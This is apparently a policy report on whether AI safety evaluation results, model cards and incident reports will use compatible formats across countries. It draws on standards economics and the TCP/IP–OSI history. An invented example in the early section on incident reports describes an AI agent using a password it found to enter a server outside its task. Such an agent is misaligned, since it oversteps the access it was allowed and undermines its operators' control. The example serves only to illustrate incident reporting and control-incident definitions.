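# Will AI safety evaluation and incident reporting formats fragment across countries?

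## What AI safety institutes exchange, and what a shared format means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at an AI Safety Summit hosted by Britain. According to TIME, the two governments wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the safety of the most advanced models themselves. Other governments then set up their own institutes. In November 2024, ten members founded an international group of these bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or "the Network" in this report).

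A developer can release one model in dozens of countries on the same day, and each government that wants to know whether the model is safe needs much the same information: how it did in tests, what its developer knows about it, and what has gone wrong with it since its release. Whether one government can use a record made for another depends largely on the record's format, the agreed structure that sets which fields a record has, what they mean and how people or software write them. Formats have fragmented if a second government has to make the record again, or loses information it needs when it uses the record.

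### Three kinds of record

An evaluation result describes how a model performed on a test. In an invented example, the model Alder 3 solves 10 of 50 computer-security tasks, with one attempt at each and a two-hour limit per attempt. An institute that wants to check this summary also needs the log of prompts, answers and scores produced by the evaluation harness, the software that runs the test. Results may come from an institute, the model's developer or a private testing firm.

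In a model card, the developer describes a model's purpose, tests and limits. For Alder 3, the developer might write that the model is a general assistant for text and code and is not for medical diagnosis. The card might also include the results that Alder 3 refused 97% of requests for help with weapons in the company's own tests, and that its refusals are less reliable in Swahili than in English. Developers often call a longer document that covers safety testing in detail a "system card". Most of the content is prose, and the developer decides what to include unless a law prescribes it.

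An incident report records something that went wrong. Suppose that on 3 June, during an internal test, an Alder 3 agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) found a password in a configuration file and used it to enter a server outside its task. Staff stopped it after eleven minutes, and no data left the company. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body, while sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The format matters more for reporting, because an official who opens a foreign filing eight months later has only its fields to work from and can't ask what a phrase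 meant, as engineers swapping notes can.

### Four layers of agreement

Two countries can agree about a record in one respect and disagree in another. It helps to keep four layers apart.

| Layer | What it settles | Invented example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | How a record gets from sender to recipient | One authority takes reports through a secure web portal, another by encrypted email |
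| Writing | Which fields a record has, and in what kind of file | One authority wants a structured data file, another a signed letter |
| Meaning | What each term in the record refers to | "Incident" includes a contained test failure in one country and only actual harm in another |
| Reporting trigger | Which events or models legally require a record | One law covers every model above a computing threshold, another only models in certain uses |

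Engineers can settle most of what the first two rows cover. They can write the format as a schema, which lets software check whether a record follows it. The software can confirm that the date field contains a date and the score field a number between 0 and 100, but not that two people who entered scores were measuring the same thing.

Suppose two regulators, A and B, adopt the same schema for evaluation results, including a field for the success rate. A's testers give the model one attempt at each task, while B's testers give it ten and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If both test the same model, and it has an independent 20% chance of solving any given task on each attempt, A will record a success rate of 20% on average and B will record about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both files will pass the schema check and load into the same database, and an official who sorts that database by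 success rate will wrongly conclude that B tested a far more dangerous model.

Differences of vocabulary, by contrast, are often easier to handle than they look. By late September 2026 President Trump had told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). American documents therefore now use "SI agents" where British ones use "AI agents", a difference that a search-and-replace can fix. A single word with two meanings, such as "incident", is harder to handle. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent took significant actions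 that nobody had instructed and that compromised its operator's controls. The definition does not require outside harm, so the Alder 3 episode could qualify. It would not qualify if an attacker had planted the instruction to use the password, because the agencies treat such an action as instructed. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. A country that counts only injuries and damage would have no record of near misses or of control incidents that caused no outside harm.

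The same guidance is voluntary, which shows why the trigger needs its own row. A government can define an incident carefully without requiring anyone to report one. If two countries used the same definition but only one required reporting, that country might collect hundreds of reports and the other a handful, even if incidents were equally common in both.

### The Network

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the Network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Italy and Germany signed the founding statement there and were potential members. But in September the United States confirmed Kenya as the last member for the time being, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Network launched in San Francisco on 21 November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya,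 Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, so France belongs both in its own right and through the EU.

The United States was the network's first chair, and compatibility was one of its stated reasons for creating the network. The U.S. Department of Commerce wanted to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", and the members jointly endorsed "interoperable principles and best practices", meaning ones that work together without being identical. Their four priorities were safety research, best practice in testing, common approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test, and inclusion and information sharing. Incident reports were not listed among them. Shortly before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had urged members to seek consensus on some safety practices,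 particularly safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and changed the group's name and purpose. The new name drops "safety" in favour of measurement, evaluation and science, and Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change narrowed the Network's remit. Of the three kinds of record, only evaluation results now clearly fall within it, and even there agreement is partial. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that early in 2026 participants in the Network's discussions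 had still not agreed how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be. The members completed their first guidance document in time for a July meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The American member, originally the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department. Its stated aims have changed more than its name. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents participation in the Network as a way to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards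 for Super Intelligence*, CAISSI's tasks include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Given that aim, the US government may well want a common format, but only if it is the American one.

It has also become less clear who will speak for the United States on such matters. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. A White House official had cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

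### Who can demand a record

Membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes does not give institutes the power to demand anything. The Network's mission statement (2024) describes its members as "technical organisations". Generally, an institute can ask a developer for a record but cannot compel the developer to provide it.

CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with developers. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed in June, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Straits Times reported that the accord AI company heads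 reached with Trump in September, which includes independent audits, is also voluntary. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, with the help of a classified benchmarking process, and a shared format would not help a foreign institute read results it has no clearance to see.

Britain's institute has no statutory power over developers either and depends on their cooperation. Japan's AI law of 2025 relies on cooperation rather than penalties. In South Korea, where an AI framework act took effect in January 2026, the science ministry holds the legal powers, not the safety institute. The European Union is the exception. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can demand documents and impose fines. Only the Commission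 can enforce these rules, so the Act gives France's national institute no such power.

An institute that relies on developers' voluntary cooperation must request records in a format they will accept, and the two sides can revise that format whenever they agree to. A regulator's form is based on a statute, which the officials in the Network cannot amend by agreeing on a template. Agreement among the institutes could therefore do much to standardize evaluation results while leaving incident forms unchanged.

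### China and India

Neither China nor India belongs to the Network, though both have set up a counterpart to its institutes. China's counterpart appeared in February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit in Paris. English sources call it the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but its Chinese name means a research network. It is an association of existing institutions rather than a single laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the safety institutes. On its website, the association claims the role of "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with security research bodies abroad, as quoted in DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*

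Its first public steps fit that description. On 11 February 2025 it hosted an official side event at the Paris summit, organised by two Chinese research institutes with support from several of its member institutions, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), a notice from one of the organisers, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Ten days later Fu (2025) complained in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that some countries were trying to shut down platforms for collaboration. China therefore has a body that could exchange records, but no seat where the ten members discuss the format of those records. The United States still tests Chinese models. CAISI's tasks include evaluating the systems of "adversary" countries, and NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which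 the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so American testers could run it without any record from a Chinese authority.

India's position is milder. The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 with a hub-and-spoke structure, in which research institutions and private partners join and take up projects under the "Safe and Trusted" part of the national AI programme (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). In March 2026 the government's magazine, *New India Samachar*, described the same structure and reported that tools and frameworks were still in development. The Network's members arranged to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026, but India was not on the membership list that Britain's institute published that summer.

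### Three possible outcomes

The simplest outcome is one common format, where a developer writes a record once and every authority accepts it. This requires the authorities to agree on how records are written and what they mean, but they can keep different triggers for reporting. A country that requires no incident reports can still read those of a country that does, though it cannot compare the two countries' totals.

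The second possibility is that each authority keeps its own format and a converter, which may be software or a set procedure, translates records from one format to another. How well this works depends on what the original record contains. If regulator B's log keeps all ten attempts at each task, a converter can produce A's figure by counting only the first attempt. But it can't produce B's figure from A's record, because different models can get the same score from A and different scores from B. A's 20% is the expected score for a model with a 20% chance of success on every task, which B would score at about 89%. It is also the expected score for a model with a 40% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest, which B would score at about 50%. A's record doesn't show which case applies, so B would have to run the test again.

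In the remaining outcome, entrenched rivals, the formats differ, no converter preserves what the other side needs, and so much software, staff habit and law depends on each format that nobody is willing to switch. A company has to report the same event three times in three versions, and an authority that receives a foreign record has to start from scratch. The definition includes entrenchment because new formats nearly always differ at first, and the differences visible in 2026 may exist only because the formats are new. The outcome could also vary among the three kinds of record. For example, evaluation logs could converge on one format while incident reports become entrenched in several.

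## The economics of compatibility

Since the 1980s, economists have studied why some rival technologies converge on one standard and others stay incompatible. Most of their models concern profit-seeking firms that sell telephones, computers or video recorders. Regulators don't sell anything, so results about firms need checking before they are used to forecast the formats of safety records.

### Network effects, inertia and lock-in

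A standard has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguished direct effects from indirect ones. A telephone becomes more useful directly with each new subscriber it can reach, while a widely owned personal computer becomes more useful indirectly, because programmers write more software for it. In their model, a buyer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is its worth to that buyer without any network and v(y) is the extra value of an expected network of y users. That network includes every brand's customers if all brands are compatible, but only one brand's customers if none are.

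Buyers have to choose before they know how large each network will be. The model has a single equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone) when all products work together, but it can have several when they don't, because buyers will pay more for the brand they expect to dominate, and that brand then dominates. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when society would lose from it. In *Choosing How to Compete*, Besen and Farrell (1994) describe firms as choosing between battling to establish a standard and competing in the ordinary way within one, and note that rivals may disagree about which they want.

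Once a standard has an installed base, a better one may fail to replace it. Farrell and Saloner (1986) argue in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that this "excess inertia" can arise because users who switch early bear a disproportionate share of the burden of temporary incompatibility. Suppose ten authorities each have their own form, and switching to a common one takes effort worth 5 units but brings a benefit of 1 unit for every other authority that has switched. If all ten switch, each ends up 4 units better off. An authority that switches alone loses 5, and it comes out ahead only if at least six others follow. All ten could want the change and still wait for one another indefinitely. Users may instead rush to a new standard and strand those who stay on the old one.

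Chance may partly determine which standard gets the installed base. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as people adopt them. In this model, chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the best and that taxes or subsidies cannot easily dislodge. *Path Dependence*, an overview of this literature, uses the example of railway gauge. A gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it, so a small early lead tends to grow.

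Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute this picture, arguing that ownership and contracts can deal with many network effects. A company that owned two connecting railways would count the benefit to both when deciding whether to re-lay the track on one of them. The dispute is hard to settle with data because a clean test would need something like a random assignment of early leads among technologies that clearly differ in quality, as Farrell and Simcoe (2011) point out in *Four Paths to Compatibility*. The objection has less force for safety records than for railways, since no government can buy another's reporting law, though governments can bargain over what their laws require.

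### A game between two regulators

Farrell and Simcoe treat the choice of a standard as a game in which both players want to agree but prefer different standards. Suppose regulators A and B have each drafted a format, and each must choose which of the two to use. The payoffs below are invented and stand for yearly net benefits.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's format** | A gets 6, B gets 4 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
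| **A uses B's format** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 6 |

Suppose a common format is worth 4 to each of two regulators, plus 2 more to the one that drafted it, because its staff and software can carry on as before. If each keeps its own format, each gets 2. If each switches to the other's format, both get nothing, because their formats are still incompatible and both have gone to the trouble of changing.

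If both regulators use A's format, A has no reason to switch, and B's payoff would fall from 4 to 2 if it went back to its own. Both using A's format is therefore an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is both using B's. Keeping separate formats is not an equilibrium, because either regulator could raise its payoff from 2 to 4 by adopting the other's format, though each would rather the other switched. If they choose simultaneously without communicating, there is also an equilibrium in which each keeps its own format with a probability of three quarters. They then end up with a common format only 37.5% of the time, and each gets 3 on average, less than the 4 it could have had by conceding at the start.

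Farrell and Simcoe describe four ways out of such a stand-off. The players can fight a standards war, each recruiting adopters in the hope that the rest will follow, or they can negotiate in a committee. A dominant player, such as a large customer or a government, can impose a standard. The players can also keep their rival standards and connect them with converters. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares committees with market leadership, in which one side commits to a standard and the other follows. Its model predicts that committees reach a common standard more often than markets do, but more slowly.

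### Why committees are slow

The Network is a committee of this kind, and there is good evidence on what delays such committees. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TCP/IP, the internet's core protocols. In Simcoe's model, each committee member sponsors a proposal. Proposals improve from round to round, so some delay is useful. Whoever has the best proposal can offer concessions to win the others over. Delay lasts too long, on average, only if members gain privately from having their own proposal chosen and concessions are also costly to make.

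To test this, Simcoe used drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. The groups use the same procedure to publish standards, which the IETF endorses, and informational or experimental papers, which it doesn't. Companies have little reason to fight over unendorsed papers, so these show how long the procedure takes without a conflict of interest. Standards took 774 days on average and the unendorsed papers 595. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participants in a group added 7.8 days to a standard, relative to the unendorsed papers. The private share rose by about 30 points over the 1990s, so commercial interest delayed a typical standard by around eight months. Depending on the method, the estimate ranges from 5.4 to 12.3 days per point. The version published in 2012 again linked the slowdown to conflicts over who gains.

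Drafts with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer still. Simcoe attributes this to such authors being less able or less willing to make concessions. Regulators whose forms follow a statute may be similar, since they have little to trade. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* shows that a neutral party can improve on a war of attrition by breaking the deadlock, even if it doesn't know which proposal is best, but no one has the authority to do this for sovereign states.

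The institutes have the advantage of an early start. Standards committees work faster before their members have committed to rival designs. Companies see little profit in contributing at that stage, so the work falls to universities and government laboratories, and an institute is well placed to do it.

### What a converter changes

If the two regulators have software that translates between their formats, each can keep its own format and still read the other's records. A regulator that does this gets 6 − x, where x is the cost of running the converter plus the value of whatever the translation loses. As long as x is below 2, each regulator gets more than 4 by keeping its own format, so both will keep their own and neither common format is an equilibrium any longer.

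Whether this outcome is better overall than a common format depends on x. With a deduction of 0.5, each regulator gets 5.5, and the total of 11 beats the 10 that a common format would bring. With a deduction of 1.5, each gets 4.5 and the total is only 9. B gains 0.5 by keeping its own format instead of adopting A's, but A loses 1.5. Farrell and Saloner (1992) reached the same conclusion in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, where they found that markets without converters are often inefficient but that converters can make matters worse. *The Economics of Networks* notes that they assume a converter gives only partial compatibility. Even with a deduction of 1.5, however, both regulators do far better than in a stalemate, where each gets 2.

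A converter that works in only one direction can make the less informative format the common one, because no converter can supply what that format leaves out. Results from ten attempts at each task can yield a one-attempt score, but not the reverse. Suppose A's format records one attempt and B's records ten, and that conversion reduces A's payoff by 1 unit. A can keep its own format, read B's records and get 5, so it has no reason to switch. B can't read A's records and gets only 2 unless it adopts A's format, which raises its payoff to 4.

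B could prevent this by withholding its full logs, which would take them back to the original game. Firms have also obstructed conversion. Farrell and Saloner found that the sole supplier of a technology may have an incentive to make conversion costly, and Farrell and Simcoe describe how Nintendo used its rights over an encryption chip to block an Atari converter that would have run Nintendo games. Confidentiality rules would give a regulator an easier way to block conversion, whatever its motive.

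*Compatibility and Proprietary Standards* gives a more hopeful result. In its model, rival firms agree to supply converters cheaply unless network effects are very large, partly because converters reduce price competition. Regulators don't charge prices, so they lack that motive, and any agreement between them would have to rest on the value of the records themselves.

A converter between two standards can help one gradually replace the other by sparing users an abrupt switch. David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, studied American electricity supply between 1890 and 1910, when alternating current competed with direct current. The rotary converter, a machine that turns one into the other, let utilities generate and transmit alternating current while still serving customers whose equipment needed direct current. David and Bunn link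 the converter to the spread of alternating current and the displacement of direct current.

### Ten formats and a hub

If each of the Network's ten members had its own format, translating directly between every pair would take 10 × 9 = 90 one-way converters. If the members agreed to route every translation through a hub format, each would need one converter into the hub and one out of it, or 20 in all. With n formats, direct translation takes n(n − 1) converters and a hub takes 2n, so the hub needs fewer when there are more than three formats.

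The saving is larger in maintenance. When one of the ten members revises its format, 18 converters must change in the direct system and two in the hub system. An eleventh member would add 20 converters to the direct system and two to the hub.

But a record now passes through two translations, and it loses any information the hub has no field for. A hub with a single field for the success rate would lose the difference between one attempt and ten, however well engineers wrote the converters. The members also have to agree on the hub, which returns them to the original game. If they chose the American format, the other nine would build 18 converters between them and the United States would build none.

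A partial agreement can still help. Farrell and Simcoe note that committees sometimes standardize only the parts members can compromise on, which lowers the cost of building converters for the rest. For safety records, countries might agree on how to write dates, model names and the number of attempts, while each keeps its own definition of an incident.

### How reporting forms differ from network protocols

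Computer networks are the classic case of strong network effects, and the best-known contest over their standards was between TCP/IP and OSI, a rival family developed through the International Organization for Standardization. Two machines without a common protocol cannot exchange anything. In Katz and Shapiro's terms, the stand-alone value r is close to zero, and the network value v(y) makes up nearly all of the total. By contrast, a regulator with its own incident form still receives reports and can investigate them or fine a company that files late, so the form would keep most of its value to that regulator even if no other country used it.

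In the game, this raises each regulator's payoff from separate formats. If it rises from 2 to 4.5, neither regulator will adopt the other's format for a payoff of 4, so separate formats become the only equilibrium. This happens even without a converter or an installed base, and even though their combined payoff of 9 is lower than it would be with a common format. Rival formats could therefore persist just because each works well enough in its own country.

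Competition can force a firm to abandon its standard, but companies must keep filling in an unpopular form for as long as the law requires it. Arthur's account of how early leads grow therefore best fits countries that have not yet written their rules, since they can copy a form that developers already know how to complete. Katz and Shapiro's finding about large and small networks probably also applies. A small country sees few incidents of its own, so it has much to gain from a large country's records, while the large country gains less in return. The large country may still want others to adopt its format, as the American aim of dominating international standards suggests, but it has little reason to change it to suit them.

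The burden of incompatible forms falls mostly on people who do not choose them. A few developers file with many regulators. Farrell and Simcoe call this use of several incompatible systems at once multi-homing, and compare it to shops accepting several payment cards. Suppose a developer has ten reportable incidents a year, must report each to ten authorities, and spends 20 hours on every additional form. The nine extra forms per incident would take 1,800 hours in total, about one employee's working year. That is a nuisance for a company that spends billions on computing, but a heavier burden for a small firm. In the first days after an incident, the forms may also occupy people who should be containing the damage.

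Instead of lobbying for a common form, large developers can keep one detailed internal record of each incident and generate every authority's version from it. Because they start from the full facts instead of another regulator's summary, they avoid much of the information loss that comes with converting between formats. With only a handful of companies involved, they could even agree on the internal record by contract, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. This would solve the companies' problem, but regulators still could not compare the records they receive.

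Statutes add inertia that markets lack. In *Understanding Carbon Lock-In*, Unruh attributes the persistence of fossil-fuel technologies partly to government institutions, as well as to firms and private bodies. A definition in a reporting law can persist in a similar way, but laws often leave the layout of a form to the agency that receives it. Theory therefore suggests that countries will converge first on how authorities write and transmit records, and last on what counts as an incident and who must report it.

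Secrecy also works against a common format by reducing what regulators gain from it. In the original game, B gains 2 units a year by giving way. If confidentiality rules stop three quarters of the records from crossing the border, that gain shrinks to half a unit, and the cost of retraining staff could easily cancel it. The same rules would make a converter less useful, since there would be fewer records to convert.

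The benefits of a common format should differ among the three kinds of record. Evaluation results come closest to a network good. Institutes want them largely for comparison, and testers who use the same harness can share tasks and tools, an indirect network effect like the one for computers and software. Incident forms least resemble a network good because they are used mostly within one country and are based on statutes. Model cards fall in between, since a developer can publish the same card everywhere until a law prescribes its contents.

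A common format may not be best even where it is achievable. Farrell (2004), in *Should Competition Policy Favor Compatibility?*, considers the widespread view that markets supply too few compatibility standards and concludes only tentatively that that view is more right than wrong. Adopting a format early could also lock everyone into a poor definition.

The models also can't be used to estimate how large any of these effects is. In the game, raising the payoff from separate formats from 2 to 4.5 turned a contest over whose format to share into a lasting separation, and the theory can't be used to work out which number is closer to the truth for a real regulator. Farrell and Simcoe found little systematic evidence on how the different paths to compatibility compare, even for commercial standards, which have decades of history.

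## How TCP/IP beat OSI

From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, two families of protocols competed to become the standard way for computers of different makes to exchange data. International committees wrote OSI, and governments, telephone companies and most large computer manufacturers backed it. TCP/IP, which came from a small group of researchers paid by the US Defense Department, won. The case is the obvious precedent for expecting working software to beat an official format. It also shows what happens when governments try to impose a common standard, something that models of competing firms mostly leave out.

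### Datagrams, virtual circuits and X.25

Both families use packet switching, which Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain invented independently in the 1960s. A telephone call at the time occupied a line from end to end until the call finished. A packet network cuts each message into short blocks so many users can share a line, and the receiving computer puts the blocks back together. The ARPANET, the first such network, started in 1969 with money from ARPA, the US military's research agency.

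Engineers disagreed about how much of the work the network should do. Suppose a message fills three packets. In a datagram network, each packet carries the full address of its destination and travels separately. The third may arrive first and the second not at all, so the receiving computer has to sort the packets and ask for the missing one. In a virtual-circuit network, the sending computer first asks for a connection. The network then chooses a route, keeps a record of it until the connection ends, and delivers the packets in order. A datagram network is simpler and can send packets around a broken switch, but it leaves reliability to computers that the network's owner doesn't control.

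Telephone authorities preferred virtual circuits. The historian Andrew Russell explains in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013) that the authorities and IBM wanted to protect revenue from their existing businesses, and that virtual circuits resembled telephone service both technically and operationally. A virtual circuit has a beginning and an end, like a call, so an operator can guarantee it and charge for it.

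This preference defeated the first attempt at an international standard. From 1972 an international group of researchers, first chaired by the American Vint Cerf, worked on a protocol using the datagrams that Louis Pouzin had designed for Cyclades, a French research network. In 1975 they submitted it to the CCITT, the international telecommunication standards body. The telecom engineers who dominated the CCITT rejected the protocol as too risky and untested. A year later the CCITT published X.25, a packet-switching standard that uses virtual circuits. Pouzin remarked that its members would accept packet switching "as long as it looks just like circuit switching". He had also publicly criticised the national telephone monopolies, and by 1978 the French government had withdrawn funding for Cyclades. Cerf resigned from the group and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, where they developed TCP/IP, which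 uses datagrams, without having to persuade any telephone company.

### Seven layers and too many options

OSI began in 1977, when representatives of the British computer industry asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for network standards that any manufacturer could follow. American and French representatives supported them. They hoped to open the market to competitors of IBM and the telephone monopolies.

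The committee's chairman, the American database expert Charles Bachman, started with a reference model that divides communication into seven layers: physical, data link, network, transport, session, presentation and application. Cables belong to the physical layer and e-mail to the application layer. Each layer uses the services of the one below it, so separate committees could write protocols for different layers at the same time.

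Dozens of delegates from ten countries attended the first full OSI meeting in early 1978. According to Russell, all had market interests to protect, and delegates from the same country often disagreed. John Day, a member of the American delegation, recalled that IBM's representatives were skilled at intervening in these disagreements, and Russell adds that they kept OSI in line with IBM's business interests. Every proposal had to pass through four stages, from working draft to international standard. Bachman had doubted that ten computer companies, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations could agree on anything in the foreseeable future.

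Dave Crocker, an engineer who worked on internet standards, also blames the decision rule. In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, Crocker (2026) writes that the OSI committees decided by unanimity at occasional long meetings, while internet engineers worked steadily by email and needed only "rough consensus", meaning strong but not complete agreement. The message he was answering mentions voting as part of OSI's procedure, so unanimity may have been more a habit than a rule. Crocker says OSI took the union of everyone's wish lists, while the internet took the intersection. If three delegations want features 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5, the union has five features and the intersection has one.

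The dispute over datagrams ended in such a union. Computer engineers wanted datagrams and telecom engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the committee put both into OSI as options. One manufacturer could support only datagrams and another only virtual circuits, and their products would be unable to communicate even though both followed the standard. A standard with ten independent yes-or-no options allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different conforming versions. A template for evaluation reports with many optional fields would carry a similar risk.

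Buyers therefore needed a "profile", a document that says which options to use. From 1983, the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) held quarterly workshops where suppliers and users negotiated these choices. ISO published the reference model in 1984, and standards for particular functions followed, but products lagged behind the standards. In 1987 the Corporation for Open Systems, a non-profit set up to test OSI products, chose TCP/IP for its own internal network. *The NBS in Action*, from History of Computer Communications, reports that the manufacturer Sun Microsystems did not yet support OSI.

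In August 1990, *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) still listed OSI's standards for routing, network management and directories as incomplete. Some of OSI's own supporters had already lost patience. In 1989, Brian Carpenter, one of its advocates, received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?"

### How TCP/IP spread

Cerf and Kahn published their design in 1974, and the Defense Department issued TCP and IP as standards in 1980. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's older protocol, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. This government mandate worked because ARPA could cut off anyone who ignored it. It also avoided the problem Farrell and Saloner describe, in which all users wait for the others to switch first.

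ARPA and another defence agency also paid researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems, including the University of California, Berkeley's version of Unix. Many scientific workstations ran Berkeley Unix, and American students learned TCP/IP by using it. NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992) suggests that TCP/IP became popular because this software was readily available, so companies could sell TCP/IP networks without investing heavily in writing their own. The TCP/IP specifications were free, whereas companies had to buy the OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was more complete and elaborate but expensive, while TCP/IP was free and you only had to load it.

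Internet engineers also tended to build prototypes while writing a specification, and sometimes they had to. If two programmers read a sentence differently, their programs fail to connect, and the group can correct the sentence before it becomes a standard. As Crocker understands it, the OSI committees did not work this way. In 1992 David Clark, a leading internet engineer, gave the practice its motto when he said "We believe in: rough consensus and running code". Russell's earlier article, *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006), treats this way of organising the work as an innovation that historians often overlook.

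Until the mid-1980s, TCP/IP grew through US government sponsorship rather than market forces, according to ETHW, an online encyclopedia of engineering history. When the government began to favour OSI, the leaders of the TCP/IP community set out to recruit more participants and teach equipment makers about their protocols. In 1991 the world spent $1.2 billion on TCP/IP hardware and software and $550 million on OSI products, according to Commerce Department figures that NIST cited. By then TCP/IP connected about 5,000 networks and a million computers.

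### The purchasing mandates

In 1985 the US National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department agreed. Two years later Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, said that once the government had formally adopted its OSI profile, the department would treat the two protocol suites as equals for two years and then make OSI the only mandatory one.

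Representatives of 19 government organisations began work on the profile, called GOSIP (Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile), in September 1986. The government published it in August 1988, and from 15 August 1990 federal agencies had to specify it when they bought network products with the functions it covered. *GOSIP Overview*, an introduction from the time, describes the standard as "compulsory and binding".

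In practice, agencies had a lot of freedom to keep using other protocols. A memo by Cerf and Mills, which gave the official view of the board that oversaw internet standards, explained that GOSIP governed purchases and did not require anyone to convert an existing network. An agency could add compatible devices to its existing network, or buy other protocols and run them alongside OSI. Its head could waive the rule if OSI would hinder the agency's mission or cost too much, and NIST had no duty to enforce it. In *GOSIP & compliance*, Cerf (2022) says that he and Mills wrote the memo so that TCP/IP could continue indefinitely while OSI matured. Cerf was hardly neutral, but NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) confirms that agencies could go on buying other protocols "for the indefinite future".

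That permission probably mattered more than the waivers. To grant a waiver, an agency head had to explain the decision in writing, send a copy to NIST, notify committees in both houses of Congress and publish a notice. An agency that bought an OSI product and used TCP/IP alongside it could skip all of this.

Some agencies may not have bought the OSI product. In *GOSIP & compliance*, a thread on an internet history mailing list, a contributor who signs as Bill (2022) recalls a lunch with Milo Medin, who ran the network at NASA's Ames Research Center. Medin pointed out that vendors had to show they could supply OSI, but customers didn't have to buy it. Sun's OSI product earned little, partly for this reason, while TCP/IP came with Sun's operating system at no extra charge. In the same thread, Malis (2022) remembers writing a plan to move a military network to OSI, and is sure it was shelved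 once the requirement for a plan had been met. Ricker (2022) adds that buyers could also describe TCP/IP as an interim solution and promise to ask for OSI money later, but warns that this is a second-hand memory.

These recollections are thirty years old and come mostly from people on the winning side, but they fit the text of the rule and what observers wrote at the time. *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (Bradner, January 1994) reported that the government had convened a review panel because the use of TCP/IP kept expanding despite GOSIP. Cerf recalls asking NIST for such a review in 1992, when he was president of the Internet Society.

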